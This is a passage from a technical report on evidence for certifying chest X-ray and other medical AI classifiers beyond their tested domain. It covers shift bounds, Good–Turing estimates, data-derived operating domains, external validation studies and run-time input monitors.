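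Neither bound is useful for the scanner update. Suppose every image from the new software has a faint pattern that the old software never produced. Then no new image could have come from the tested distribution. The total variation distance is 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%. The density ratio has a zero in the denominator, so w is infinite. The classifier might still read the new images well, but we cannot infer this from the old test.

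This situation is common with image data. According to *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), total variation tends to be very large and is hard to estimate from a finite sample. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that weighting each example by its density ratio does not work where the old data fail to cover the new conditions, which is typical of high-dimensional problems. The emphysema calculation avoided this difficulty by sorting images into two broad groups, and the manufacturer had tested both.

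Researchers have tried to shrink the distance by comparing the distributions only on sets where two classifiers from the same family disagree. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* presents a bound that uses this smaller distance. The bound also includes the lowest combined error that any one classifier in the family could achieve on both distributions. A manufacturer cannot measure that error without correctly labelled images from the new conditions, and if it had those, it could test its classifier on them directly.

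Unlabelled images from a new hospital are easier to get than labelled ones, but they don't show whether the classifier reads that hospital's X-rays correctly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues studied reweighting labelled training examples to match unlabelled data from a new setting. They found pairs of learning tasks that look identical from the available input data, yet reweighting significantly improves learning in one and dramatically worsens it in the other. Their result concerns training, but a tester who has only unlabelled images lacks the same information.

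### Limiting exposure instead

If a manufacturer cannot show how the classifier behaves on untested inputs, it can try to show that such inputs are rare. Let u be the share of inputs in use that the test left out, such as images from updated scanners or children's X-rays that arrive by mistake. If the error rate is a on tested inputs and b on untested ones, the total is

E = (1 − u) · a + u · b.

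If testing doesn't cover 5% of inputs, and the system's error rate is 30% on those inputs and 2% on the rest, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%.

In practice, b is usually unknown and could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the total lies between 1.9% and 6.9%. The difference between these limits is always u, as the table shows for a tested error rate of 2%.

| Untested share | Total if b = 30% | Total if b is unknown |
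|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.14% | 1.99% to 2.49% |
| 1% | 2.28% | 1.98% to 2.98% |
| 2% | 2.56% | 1.96% to 3.96% |
| 5% | 3.40% | 1.90% to 6.90% |
| 10% | 4.80% | 1.80% to 11.80% |

Suppose the certificate allows a total error rate of 3%. If b is unknown, the manufacturer must keep the share of untested inputs to about 1%. If it can show that the classifier is wrong on no more than 30% of untested inputs, the permitted share rises to about 3.6%. Evidence about how often untested inputs occur and evidence about how the classifier handles them can therefore partly substitute for each other. If the limit were 2%, the same as the tested error rate, no untested inputs could be allowed while b was unknown. A manufacturer that relies on untested inputs being rare therefore needs a tested error rate below the limit.

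Domain testing can substitute for OOD evidence when u is bounded, because the test supplies a and the bound makes it unnecessary to know b. But the bound on u is a factual claim about hospitals and needs its own evidence.

That evidence is fairly easy to gather for conditions that people can recognise. The manufacturer could examine 299 randomly chosen cases from actual use and check the patient's age, the scanner's software version and so on, without having to diagnose the patients. If every case belongs to a tested kind, the zero-failure rule puts the untested share below 1% with 95% confidence. However, if the test result also has 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong could be as high as 10%, so the manufacturer may need larger samples for both.

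Engineering controls can provide better evidence than a survey. A hospital could agree to postpone scanner updates until the manufacturer has tested them, or the product could refuse files from an unknown software version. Kaakai and colleagues describe a similar restriction for the take-off system. The engineers lack enough data for take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model to sea level and above, and other parts of the system handle lower take-offs. A run-time monitor, which rejects suspicious inputs during use, extends this kind of restriction to conditions that are harder to specify.

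If testing covers all but 1% of the two million X-rays a hospital network takes each year, nobody knows how well the classifier performs on the remaining 20,000. The assessor should therefore ask for an estimate of harm as well as the untested percentage.

### Estimating the share of unseen cases

A survey of cases can count only the conditions that the surveyors know to look for. To estimate how many kinds of case have not appeared at all, statisticians use a method named after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing. The tester sorts n cases into kinds and counts the kinds that appear exactly once. If there are f₁ of these, the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is

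f₁ / n.

If we remove one case from the sample at random, its kind will be missing from the remaining cases only if it appeared once in the full sample, which has probability f₁/n. The next new case is in nearly the same position as the removed one, so the probability that it belongs to an unseen kind is also about f₁/n.

If a manufacturer sorts 10,000 consecutive X-rays by scanner, posture, implant and visible disease, and finds 60 kinds with a single image each, then an estimated 0.6% of future images would be of a kind that the sample does not contain. The observed frequencies alone would put that share at zero because, as *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains, they divide all the probability among the kinds that did appear.

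The estimate is imprecise in small samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. For 10,000 images, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.8 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate of 0.6%. For 100,000 images, it is about 0.25 points. The true unseen share also varies from one sample to the next. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses a theorem that bounds this variation. By its formula, a sample of about 30,000 is large enough that the unseen share has less than a 5% chance of exceeding its average by one percentage point.

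If the 10,000 images were a random sample from use and radiologists checked the answers, the resulting bound on the overall error rate already allows for unseen kinds, so adding the Good–Turing figure of 0.6 percentage points would count them twice. The figure is useful for estimating how many patients belong to kinds with no test results. If someone assembled the test set by hand, the manufacturer can instead take a fresh sample from use and count the cases that have no counterpart in the set.

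The share of cases that count as unseen depends on how finely the tester divides them. It is zero if all adult chest X-rays count as one kind, and 100% if any difference in a pixel makes a new kind, since every image is then unique. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass* with movement data from wearable sensors. When they sorted 1,533 short recordings by activity alone, they had 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 kinds, and then adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With each refinement, a larger share of the recordings fell into kinds with few examples.

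Pal and colleagues define a kind of case as poorly supported if it has fewer than a chosen number of examples. This is sensible because a single correct answer is little evidence of reliability. Their main result is that about 95% of cases belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples, both in one of their wearable datasets and in a set of hospital admissions. The hospital figure deserves little weight because it comes from only 275 admissions, sorted by diagnosis code. With 95% in rare kinds, only about 14 admissions shared a code with at least four others. A larger sample would probably lower the percentage substantially. The two datasets also agree partly because the researchers divided the sensor data more finely for this comparison.

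They also present the Good–Turing formula but compute their results from observed frequencies, which wrongly assign no probability to kinds that never appeared. They describe the split between supported and unsupported cases as a ceiling on accuracy. The split uses the same arithmetic as the mixture of tested and untested inputs, and it holds for any division of the cases. It limits accuracy only if the model does poorly on the unsupported kinds, which has to be measured separately.

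The Good–Turing estimate also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. It can indicate roughly how many rare implants the sample missed, but it cannot be used to predict a scanner update, because nothing in the data from before the update distinguishes a scanner that will soon change from one that will not.

### Drawing the boundary from the data

Another approach is to move the written boundary so that it matches the data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, construct an ODD from recorded operation instead of asking experts to write it. Their method has four main steps:

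1. Place a smooth hill over each recorded point. Its height is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. Points with close neighbours get wide hills, and isolated points get narrow ones.
2. Combine the hills into one score between 0 and 1, which is high wherever recorded points are near.
3. If the data include points known to be outside the domain, shrink the hills that reach them until their scores are low enough.
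4. Use recorded points that played no part in building the hills to choose a cut-off. Engineers decide in advance what share of ordinary cases they are willing to exclude, for instance 10%.

If αᵢ(x) is the height of hill i at the point x, the combined score is

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x)).

Two hills of height 0.5 therefore give a score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, one giving vertical advice and the other horizontal. They used 622,110 recorded points for the vertical system and 385,925 for the horizontal one, then checked a million further points for each against the known domain. More than 99% of the points inside the region the method derived were also inside the known domain, compared with 79% of all the points checked for the vertical system and 74% for the horizontal one.

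The region was much smaller than the true domain. At the cut-off designed to exclude 10% of ordinary cases, it contained 59% of the test points inside the vertical system's domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's. These figures are consistent with the 10% target because the target applies to cases distributed like the recordings, and many of the test points lay in parts of the domain that the recorded aircraft never visited.

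This caution is an advantage for certification because the derived boundary tends to leave out conditions that nobody has observed, which shrinks the hard cell of the two-by-two table. A simpler method, which stretches a surface around the outermost points and accepts everything inside it, is worse at excluding such conditions. When the researchers deliberately removed a region from the vertical system's data, the surface included 55% of the test points from that region. The derived boundary included 4%, and 0.55% when given examples of what to exclude.

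The derived region shows where data are dense, not where the system is safe. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that it includes unsafe conditions if they were recorded and excludes valid conditions that were not. A model can also fail under well-recorded conditions, so the method does not find the "actual" domain that Ryan and McDermid want to extract from the model itself. Christensen and colleagues present their result as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case. They have not tested what happens when conditions change between development and use, or when some of the recorded points are mislabeled.

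It is also unclear how well the approach would transfer to X-rays. The vertical collision-avoidance system has a handful of inputs, and distances between them are meaningful. Even in a synthetic test with five dimensions and few data points, the derived region depended strongly on one setting. At a fixed cut-off, its overlap with the true domain was at most 3% under the default rule for that setting and up to 59% with another value. A full-size digital X-ray has millions of pixels, so a manufacturer would first have to compress each image into a few numbers, as in the cell-based method for estimating failure rates. If the compression keeps the new pattern in the images after the scanner update, the boundary may exclude every patient at the hospital. Otherwise, the boundary will accept them all, whether or not the classifier can still read their X-rays.

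## Does performance inside the tested domain predict performance outside it?

The mathematical bounds describe the worst case, in which a classifier can be wrong on every image after a scanner update. Most changes do less damage. To find out what usually happens, researchers train many models on the same data and test each one on both fresh data of the same kind and data that have changed.

### A straight line through thousands of models

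In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted accuracy on changed data against accuracy on ordinary test data for more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. For many kinds of change, the points fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in one accuracy that a straight-line fit to the other explains. If R² is 1, every model is exactly on the line.

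| Training data | Changed data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | New photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet (a large photograph collection) | New photographs, collected in nearly the same way | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
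| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in other places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 0.536 | 63 |

Training a model for longer, changing its settings, or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a different and usually larger dataset, sometimes put it on another line, as it did with the wildlife photographs.

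These results suggest that a developer who improves a model's ordinary test accuracy will usually improve its accuracy on changed data too. Miller and colleagues also found that accuracy on changed data was predictable even when it was far from ordinary test accuracy, whereas a bound based on the distance between the two distributions can predict it closely only when the two accuracies are almost equal.

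### Predictable and still much worse

A high correlation means that models keep roughly the same order. It does not limit how far they all fall. Miller and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which each input is a signal plus random noise. The change in conditions multiplies the signal by α and the noise by γ, and shifts the inputs in a random direction. For a classifier that draws a straight boundary between two classes, accuracy depends on the ratio of signal to noise, so

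Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before),

where Φ⁻¹ is the conversion to standard deviations used in randomised smoothing. The random shift has almost no effect when inputs have many dimensions, because a random direction is then nearly at right angles to the one the classifier relies on.

In one simulation, Miller and colleagues set α to 0.7 and γ to 1. The formula then gives the following error rates.

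| Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 5% | 12.5% |
| 2% | 7.5% |
| 1% | 5.2% |
| 0.17% | 2% |

The correlation here is perfect, and the best model before the change is still the best after it. But a manufacturer with a 2% limit on the error rate would need a rate of about 0.17% in the original test to stay within that limit after the change.

The manufacturer also has to know the slope of the line. Measuring the slope requires correctly labelled data from the new conditions, which nobody has before a scanner update.

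### Where the line breaks

The formula holds only if the change is unrelated to the model. An attacker who knows the model can choose a change that specifically hurts it, and the linear relationship then no longer holds. The formula also requires the noise to keep the same statistical pattern. When Miller and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, R² was 0.93 if the noise had the same pattern as the photographs, but only 0.44 if it was equally strong in every direction.

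Miller and colleagues' most worrying exception for medicine is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which models look for breast cancer that has spread. The out-of-domain test images came from a hospital that supplied no training images, and they differed mainly in how laboratories stained and scanned the tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy on ordinary test data, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. This variation remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs, and artificially varying the training images reduced it but did not remove it.

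They suspect that similar images from the same slide or hospital are part of the cause. When they filled a CIFAR-10 test set with near-copies of a few images, accuracy on the changed data became harder to predict. This is the effective sample size problem described earlier, because thousands of tissue images from a few slides can amount to a small test.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the correlation between accuracy inside and outside the tested domain can even turn negative when training data contain wrong labels and the inputs contain many nuisance features (details irrelevant to the task). For example, a network might fit mislabelled X-rays by memorising irrelevant details that then differ at a new hospital. Medical datasets often have both wrong labels and nuisance features. Many developers use software to extract labels from written reports,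 which can introduce errors.

More recent work on chest X-rays finds a weaker correlation than the one for photographs. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, compared 44 models on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and on four outside datasets. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correlation between NIH and outside AUC was 0.79 to 0.83 on three of the datasets (R² of 0.62 to 0.69). On the fourth, which covers only pneumonia, it was 0.45 (R² of 0.20).

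Mahbub and Biswas also propose a score that requires no outside data. It compares how much a model's outputs differ between two X-rays of the same patient (SV, averaged over many pairs) and between X-rays of different patients (AV):

score = 1 − SV / AV.

A model scores close to 1 if its outputs depend more on the patient than on how the image was taken. On the three broader datasets, the score ranked the models with a correlation of about 0.85, but it was not significantly better than the NIH AUC in a direct comparison.

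Such a ranking could help a manufacturer choose between candidates, but it does not give the chosen candidate's error rate. The formula also gives a perfect score to the program that never flags a collapsed lung. That program gives every X-ray the same output, so SV and AV are both zero, and the researchers add a tiny constant to AV to avoid dividing by zero. Mahbub and Biswas list models with nearly constant outputs among the method's known failures.

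### Models that a test cannot tell apart

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well in ordinary testing. If those models handle new conditions differently, the developer gets a good or a bad one partly by chance.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes an experiment with 50 copies of a network trained on ImageNet, differing only in the random seed. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies gave different answers on 16% of the ordinary images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows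 everyday objects in unusual settings.

D'Amour and colleagues tested ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on 287 images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on 3,712 ordinary images. A smaller sample produces some extra variation by itself, but a statistical test suggested that sample size did not explain all of it (p = 0.007).

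On each of the four familiar camera types, the predicted probabilities of two of the ten models matched the true frequency of disease about equally well. On the fifth, the two models behaved quite differently from each other. A manufacturer that had tested only the familiar types would have had no reason to prefer either model.

A similar experiment with ten models for skin conditions was less conclusive. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but for most types the variation was consistent with chance. The exception was type IV on a six-point scale from light to dark (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

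These findings are compatible with the straight lines because the two studies compared different groups of models. Miller and colleagues included poor, average and excellent models, so test accuracy varied widely and could explain much of the difference between them. The 50 ImageNet copies had almost identical test accuracy, so it could not explain how they differed. Similarly, height helps to predict weight among adults in general, but not among adults who are all 175 centimetres tall. A manufacturer choosing between several finished candidates is in a situation closer to that of the ImageNet copies, because it will already have discarded the poor models.

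Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, extended the comparison to five properties: accuracy on ordinary data, robustness to distribution shift, robustness to deliberate manipulation, quality of confidence estimates, and ability to detect foreign inputs. They tested more than 500 models on three tasks, which used wildlife photographs, satellite images and the Camelyon17 tissue images. Most pairs of properties had an R² below 0.2. The R² between ordinary accuracy and robustness to shift was 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07 on the three tasks.

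This result can be consistent with a linear relationship between accuracy before and after a change, because Corso and colleagues define robustness as accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before it. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 64% and another from 90% to 72%. The second model is still more accurate after the change, but both have a robustness of 0.8, so accuracy does not predict robustness. They also subtracted the average for each family of training methods before calculating the correlations. This removes any pattern that arises because some methods, such as combining several models, improve several properties at once.

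They also checked whether robustness to one change implies robustness to another. Accuracy under one change was more closely related to ordinary accuracy than to accuracy under another change. A classifier that is accurate on blurred images may therefore still fail on images from a new scanner. In its account of the project, CSET warns that improving the measured properties may not improve unmeasured ones, including real-world performance.

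Models that perform about equally well on data like their training data can still differ on outside data. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compared an adapted version of DINOv2, a foundation model, with two networks trained specifically to outline structures in medical images. Developers pretrain foundation models on very large datasets and then adapt them to many tasks. The approaches performed about equally well on data like the training data, but the foundation model's outlines overlapped better with the correct ones on all eight outside datasets, although it did better on only 55% to 62% of individual images. A manufacturer that tested only on data like the training data could have chosen either approach.

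### Does performance fall off a cliff?

Image classifiers make far more mistakes inside their tested domain than critical systems are usually allowed to make, and outside it their performance mostly declines gradually. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, therefore questions both parts of the claim, often made by engineers, that learned systems are brittle because they work well inside the tested domain and fail abruptly outside it.

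Lohn altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and black squares that hide part of the picture. Each alteration had ten levels of severity. Five networks, none trained to handle such damage, then classified the altered photographs. Accuracy usually declined gradually as the damage increased, but sometimes dropped suddenly. The ranking of the networks depended on the type of damage. Two closely related networks handled changes in brightness well, while two others handled noise better. All five lost more accuracy when many small squares covered the picture than when one large square covered the same area.

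Lohn also cites results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. Its word error rate was 5% on clear recordings of people reading aloud, 23% for speakers with Indian accents, and 22% with real background noise. Human transcribers had error rates of about 6%, 22% and 12% on the same recordings, so the system was clearly worse than people only on the noisy ones.

A gradual decline helps if the remaining performance is still useful, but it may not help much when a certificate sets a fixed limit. An error rate that rises from 5% to 23% would exceed almost any limit the system had met on clear recordings, even though the rise looks gradual on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%.

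Gradual decline in performance is also easier to use for prediction when the change in conditions has a scale. A manufacturer can test two levels of blur and make a reasonable guess about performance at a level in between. Scanner software updates and rare implants have no such scale. Lohn suggests that certifiers might have to sort conditions into rough categories, from "in-distribution" to "very far OOD", and estimate how often each will occur.

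### A new hospital is usually inside the intended use

Researchers usually examine how diagnostic AI performs on new data through external validation, which tests a model on patients from sites that played no part in its development. An intended use of "adult chest X-rays" still covers adults at these sites, even though researchers often call their data out-of-distribution (OOD), which may be accurate relative to the training data. A manufacturer therefore cannot use the limits of the certificate to excuse a poor result there.

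Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) published one of the best-known early studies, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three US institutions, 112,120 of them from the NIH, trained networks on data from different combinations of hospitals, and tested them at outside sites. Mahbub and Biswas cite the study as evidence that chest X-ray classifiers perform worse when moved between hospitals.

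The loss in performance outside the tested domain varies a lot. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026), five networks learned to classify tissue images from one Dutch hospital. Their mean AUC was 0.98 on slides held back from training, and 0.94 on 34,904 images from a second Dutch hospital that prepared and stained its slides differently. The share of pairs in which the healthy image got the higher score therefore tripled, from 2% to 6%. The 0.98 is less certain than it looks, because each network was tested on only two slides from the first hospital.

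A model's performance can drop as much within one institution as between institutions. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model for detecting COVID-19 on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. The first set covered 9,860 patients from February 2020 to February 2021, and the second covered 5,893 patients from March 2020 to January 2022. The AUC was 0.76 on the first and 0.67 on the second, so counting the hospitals in a test is only part of assessing how well a model generalizes.

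### When the ranking transfers and the threshold does not

AUC measures only how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones. A product that flags patients also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises an alert, and a threshold can fail at a new hospital even if the model still ranks patients well there.

Suppose a product flags every patient who scores above 0.55. At one hospital, ill patients score between 0.6 and 0.9 and healthy patients score between 0.3 and 0.5, so the product makes no mistakes. At a second hospital, slightly darker images lower every score by 0.3. Ill patients now score between 0.3 and 0.6 and healthy patients between 0 and 0.2, so the AUC is still perfect, but the product misses nearly all the ill patients.

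Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria found this pattern in real data in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). They trained two networks of different design on NIH X-rays and tested them on 21,834 other NIH images, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Because the outside datasets cover fewer conditions, the table compares each site with the NIH on the same conditions.

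| Outside site | Network | AUC at the NIH | AUC at the outside site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (8 conditions) | DenseNet-121 | 0.857 | 0.824 |
| Stanford (8 conditions) | ViT-B/16 | 0.844 | 0.803 |
| Hanoi (10 conditions) | DenseNet-121 | 0.829 | 0.893 |
| Hanoi (10 conditions) | ViT-B/16 | 0.817 | 0.886 |

The small losses at Stanford concealed large drops in sensitivity, the share of affected images that a network flags, for some conditions. DenseNet-121's sensitivity to oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, which means it found only one of the 121 Stanford images with oedema. ViT-B/16 found none. DenseNet-121's sensitivity to an enlarged heart fell from 40.9% to 13.6%, yet its AUC for both conditions stayed above 0.82. Other sensitivities rose, which usually means more false alarms as well.

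Chapagai and colleagues think cleaner labels may explain the networks' higher AUC in Hanoi. Five radiologists agreed on the labels there, whereas software extracted the NIH labels from radiologists' reports. If the cleaner labels do explain the gain, the networks were better on the NIH data than their score suggested, and the comparison reflects a change in label quality as well as a change of hospital.

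A hospital could correct the threshold with its own labelled images. The manufacturer would then have to show that the correction procedure works at every site, because a certificate based on the original threshold would describe a product the hospital no longer uses.

The Stanford result also shows why a certificate's exact wording matters. Among images with a known beam direction, the X-ray beam passed from front to back in 84% of those from Stanford and 38% of those from the NIH. Hospitals often take front-to-back images of patients who are too ill to stand. If a product is approved for all adults, missing the oedema is a failure within its intended use. The invented classifier covers only patients who stand or sit upright, so its manufacturer could argue that many of these images fall outside its claim.

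### Right answers for the wrong reason

One cause of failure at new sites is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that happens to accompany the disease in the training data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* lists patient positioning and text printed on the image as examples. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink because doctors had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous.

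Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported systems that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined such systems with techniques that show which parts of an image influence the output. The systems relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and they failed at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues attribute this to how developers had collected the training data, which they call a nearly ideal setting for shortcuts. If every positive image comes from one hospital and every negative image from another, a network can reach perfect accuracy by recognising the hospital.

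A held-back test set cannot expose this, because it contains the same cue. External validation often can, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that it does not prove that a model relies on real signs of disease. The new hospital may share the cue. If two hospitals both photograph their sickest patients lying down, a model that has learned to recognise the posture will do well at both. For the certificate, good results at the second hospital are still evidence of reliability there, but they don't show how the model will perform at a third hospital with different practices.

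Researchers can also search a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a product on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each respond to one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate positive images from negative ones, the dataset contains a shortcut of that kind. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can miss shortcuts based on cues for which no one has built a detector.

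Heatmaps that highlight the areas behind a decision are a popular but weak way to check a finished model. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the heatmap's brightest point fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for 520 findings in the Stanford images. It did for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with ViT-B/16. Radiologists who marked a single point placed it inside the outlined area for 88.8%.

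Shortcuts also undermine attempts to predict outside performance without labelled outside data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for doing this and found that they failed on datasets in which an irrelevant attribute was strongly tied to the right answer. On another dataset, split into groups without such a tie, five of the methods ranked models reasonably well, with average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. The methods therefore work best when shortcuts are absent, but the manufacturer is usually still trying to establish that they are.

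### The same product name at different hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model, a product in daily use, has varied widely in performance. It is built into Epic's electronic patient records and warns staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUCs in external validations of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance (0.5), to 0.83.

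Part of that range may come from how the studies score the model. The model updates its prediction repeatedly during a hospital stay, but many researchers reduce each stay to one score per patient. This choice affects the result, because a warning can count as a success even if it came too late to help, after doctors had already recognised the infection.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. In 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, a clear improvement over the first version. But performance still varied considerably between institutions, and staff received a lot of alerts, many of them false.

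*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version of the model used the same fixed formula everywhere, while the second learns from local data. Local training can adapt the model to a hospital's patients, but it also means that two hospitals may run different models under the same product name. For certification, a good result at one hospital is therefore evidence that the training procedure works, but only indirect evidence about the model at the other.

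### Favourable results and the patients behind them

Systems can also perform well in external tests. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* tested a commercial product on 948 emergency patients with breathing difficulties in 2020, using two radiologists' readings as the reference. The AUC was 0.923. The product flagged 95.4% of the X-rays with signs of pneumonia and cleared 66.0% of the others, and 80.2% of its alerts were correct.

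This is good evidence for emergency departments with similar patients, but the last figure depends heavily on how many patients have signs of pneumonia. The published percentages imply that about 59% of those tested did, which is plausible for breathless patients during a pandemic. On a ward where only 10% do, the same product with the same sensitivity would flag 95 of every 1,000 patients correctly and 306 wrongly, so only about 24% of its alerts would be right. Doctors might start to ignore it, even though it would be just as good at reading X-rays.

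A randomised trial can support a stronger conclusion because it randomly assigns patients to AI-supported reading and lets researchers compare outcomes. A prominent example is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography. Its results apply directly to women who attend that kind of screening programme, but they do not show how the software would perform on women who already have symptoms, or on mammography machines that the programme does not use.

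With foundation models, it can be hard to tell whether a dataset counts as external. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on up to 3.5 million chest X-rays from one institution. One model, RAD-DINO, performed worse on the public dataset from Hanoi as the amount of additional data grew. The researchers note that this can happen when the test data resemble the model's original pretraining data more than the new data. A dataset that the manufacturer has never used can therefore still resemble data the model was trained on. The researchers also caution that small public datasets often provide little evidence of how well a foundation model will perform elsewhere.

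### How many hospitals are enough?

These medical studies tested systems on the intended kind of image in a new place, at a new time or with new equipment. None used images from outside the approved domain, such as an X-ray of a foot or an adult's X-ray filed under a child's name. The failures therefore show that a test at one or two hospitals covers only a small part of the approved domain, and they are not an argument against testing across it.

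Suppose a manufacturer tests its classifier at two randomly chosen outside hospitals and finds no serious problem at either. By the zero-failure rule, at 95% confidence, the share of hospitals with a serious problem could still be as high as 78%. After four clean results, it could be as high as 53%. Getting this upper limit below 10% takes clean results at 29 hospitals, as calculated earlier.

Public datasets are not a random sample of hospitals either. Chapagai et al. and Mahbub and Biswas both used the Stanford and Hanoi collections, and any developer can compare models on them before release. The collections also contain few cases of some diseases. The Stanford set had 16 images with a collapsed lung and the Hanoi set had 18. A classifier that found all 16 could still miss up to 17% of such cases.

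The sepsis validation recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients. A small hospital can't confirm a miss rate below 1% this way, since that would take 299 patients with the disease, but it can detect a large drop in sensitivity. If DenseNet-121 had been as sensitive to oedema at Stanford as it was originally, it would have had about a 0.4% chance of missing ten affected patients in a row. At its actual sensitivity there, the chance was 92%.

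## Can detecting unfamiliar inputs during use replace evidence about them?

A manufacturer that has no evidence about unfamiliar inputs can certify reliability inside the domain and add a run-time monitor meant to reject other inputs or hand them to a person. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) describes this arrangement for a system that uses a camera to estimate an aircraft's position on a runway. The specification covers sideways offsets of up to 10 metres and rotations of up to 15 degrees. The model doesn't have to be accurate beyond those limits, but it has to detect when the aircraft is outside them and reject the image.

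Comparing the model's own estimate with the limits would not be enough, because an aircraft that is 12 metres off would pass the check if the model estimated 8. Valentin still expects the model to work in irregular lighting, on different runways and with objects that nobody could define beforehand. Rejecting all images with these conditions would be safe only if the aircraft had another way to find its position, and it would make the system much less useful.

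### Checking the conditions and checking the data

Some monitors compare recorded facts with the operational design domain (ODD). For the X-ray classifier, a monitor could read the patient's age, the body part, and the scanner's make and software version from the image file. Other monitors examine the image itself or the numbers the network calculates from it.

*Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* describes several checks of the second type for a chest X-ray classifier, meant to catch inputs such as limb X-rays uploaded by mistake. The simplest check flags an input when the network's confidence in its top label is too low. But if the labels cover only diseases, a healthy chest may also score low on all of them.

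Another check measures distance in feature space. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it gives an answer. If z is this list for a new image, μ is the average list for the training images and Σ describes how the features vary together, the Mahalanobis distance is

D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

With a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. A difference of 5 units gives a D of 5 if the feature's standard deviation is 1 unit, but only 0.5 if it is 10 units. Density methods instead estimate how many training examples lie near the new image, much as Christensen and colleagues used hills to draw a domain boundary.

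The two types of monitor miss different inputs.

| Input | Check on recorded attributes | Check on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Foot | Rejects it if the file names the body part | Should find it easy to reject |
| Child whose recorded age is wrong | Accepts it | May accept it, since the training archive contained children |
| Image after a scanner software update | Rejects it only if the check includes the software version | Rejects it only if the change affects the features or confidence enough |
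| Adult with a rare implant | Accepts it, since no attribute describes implants | Depends on how much the implant changes the features |
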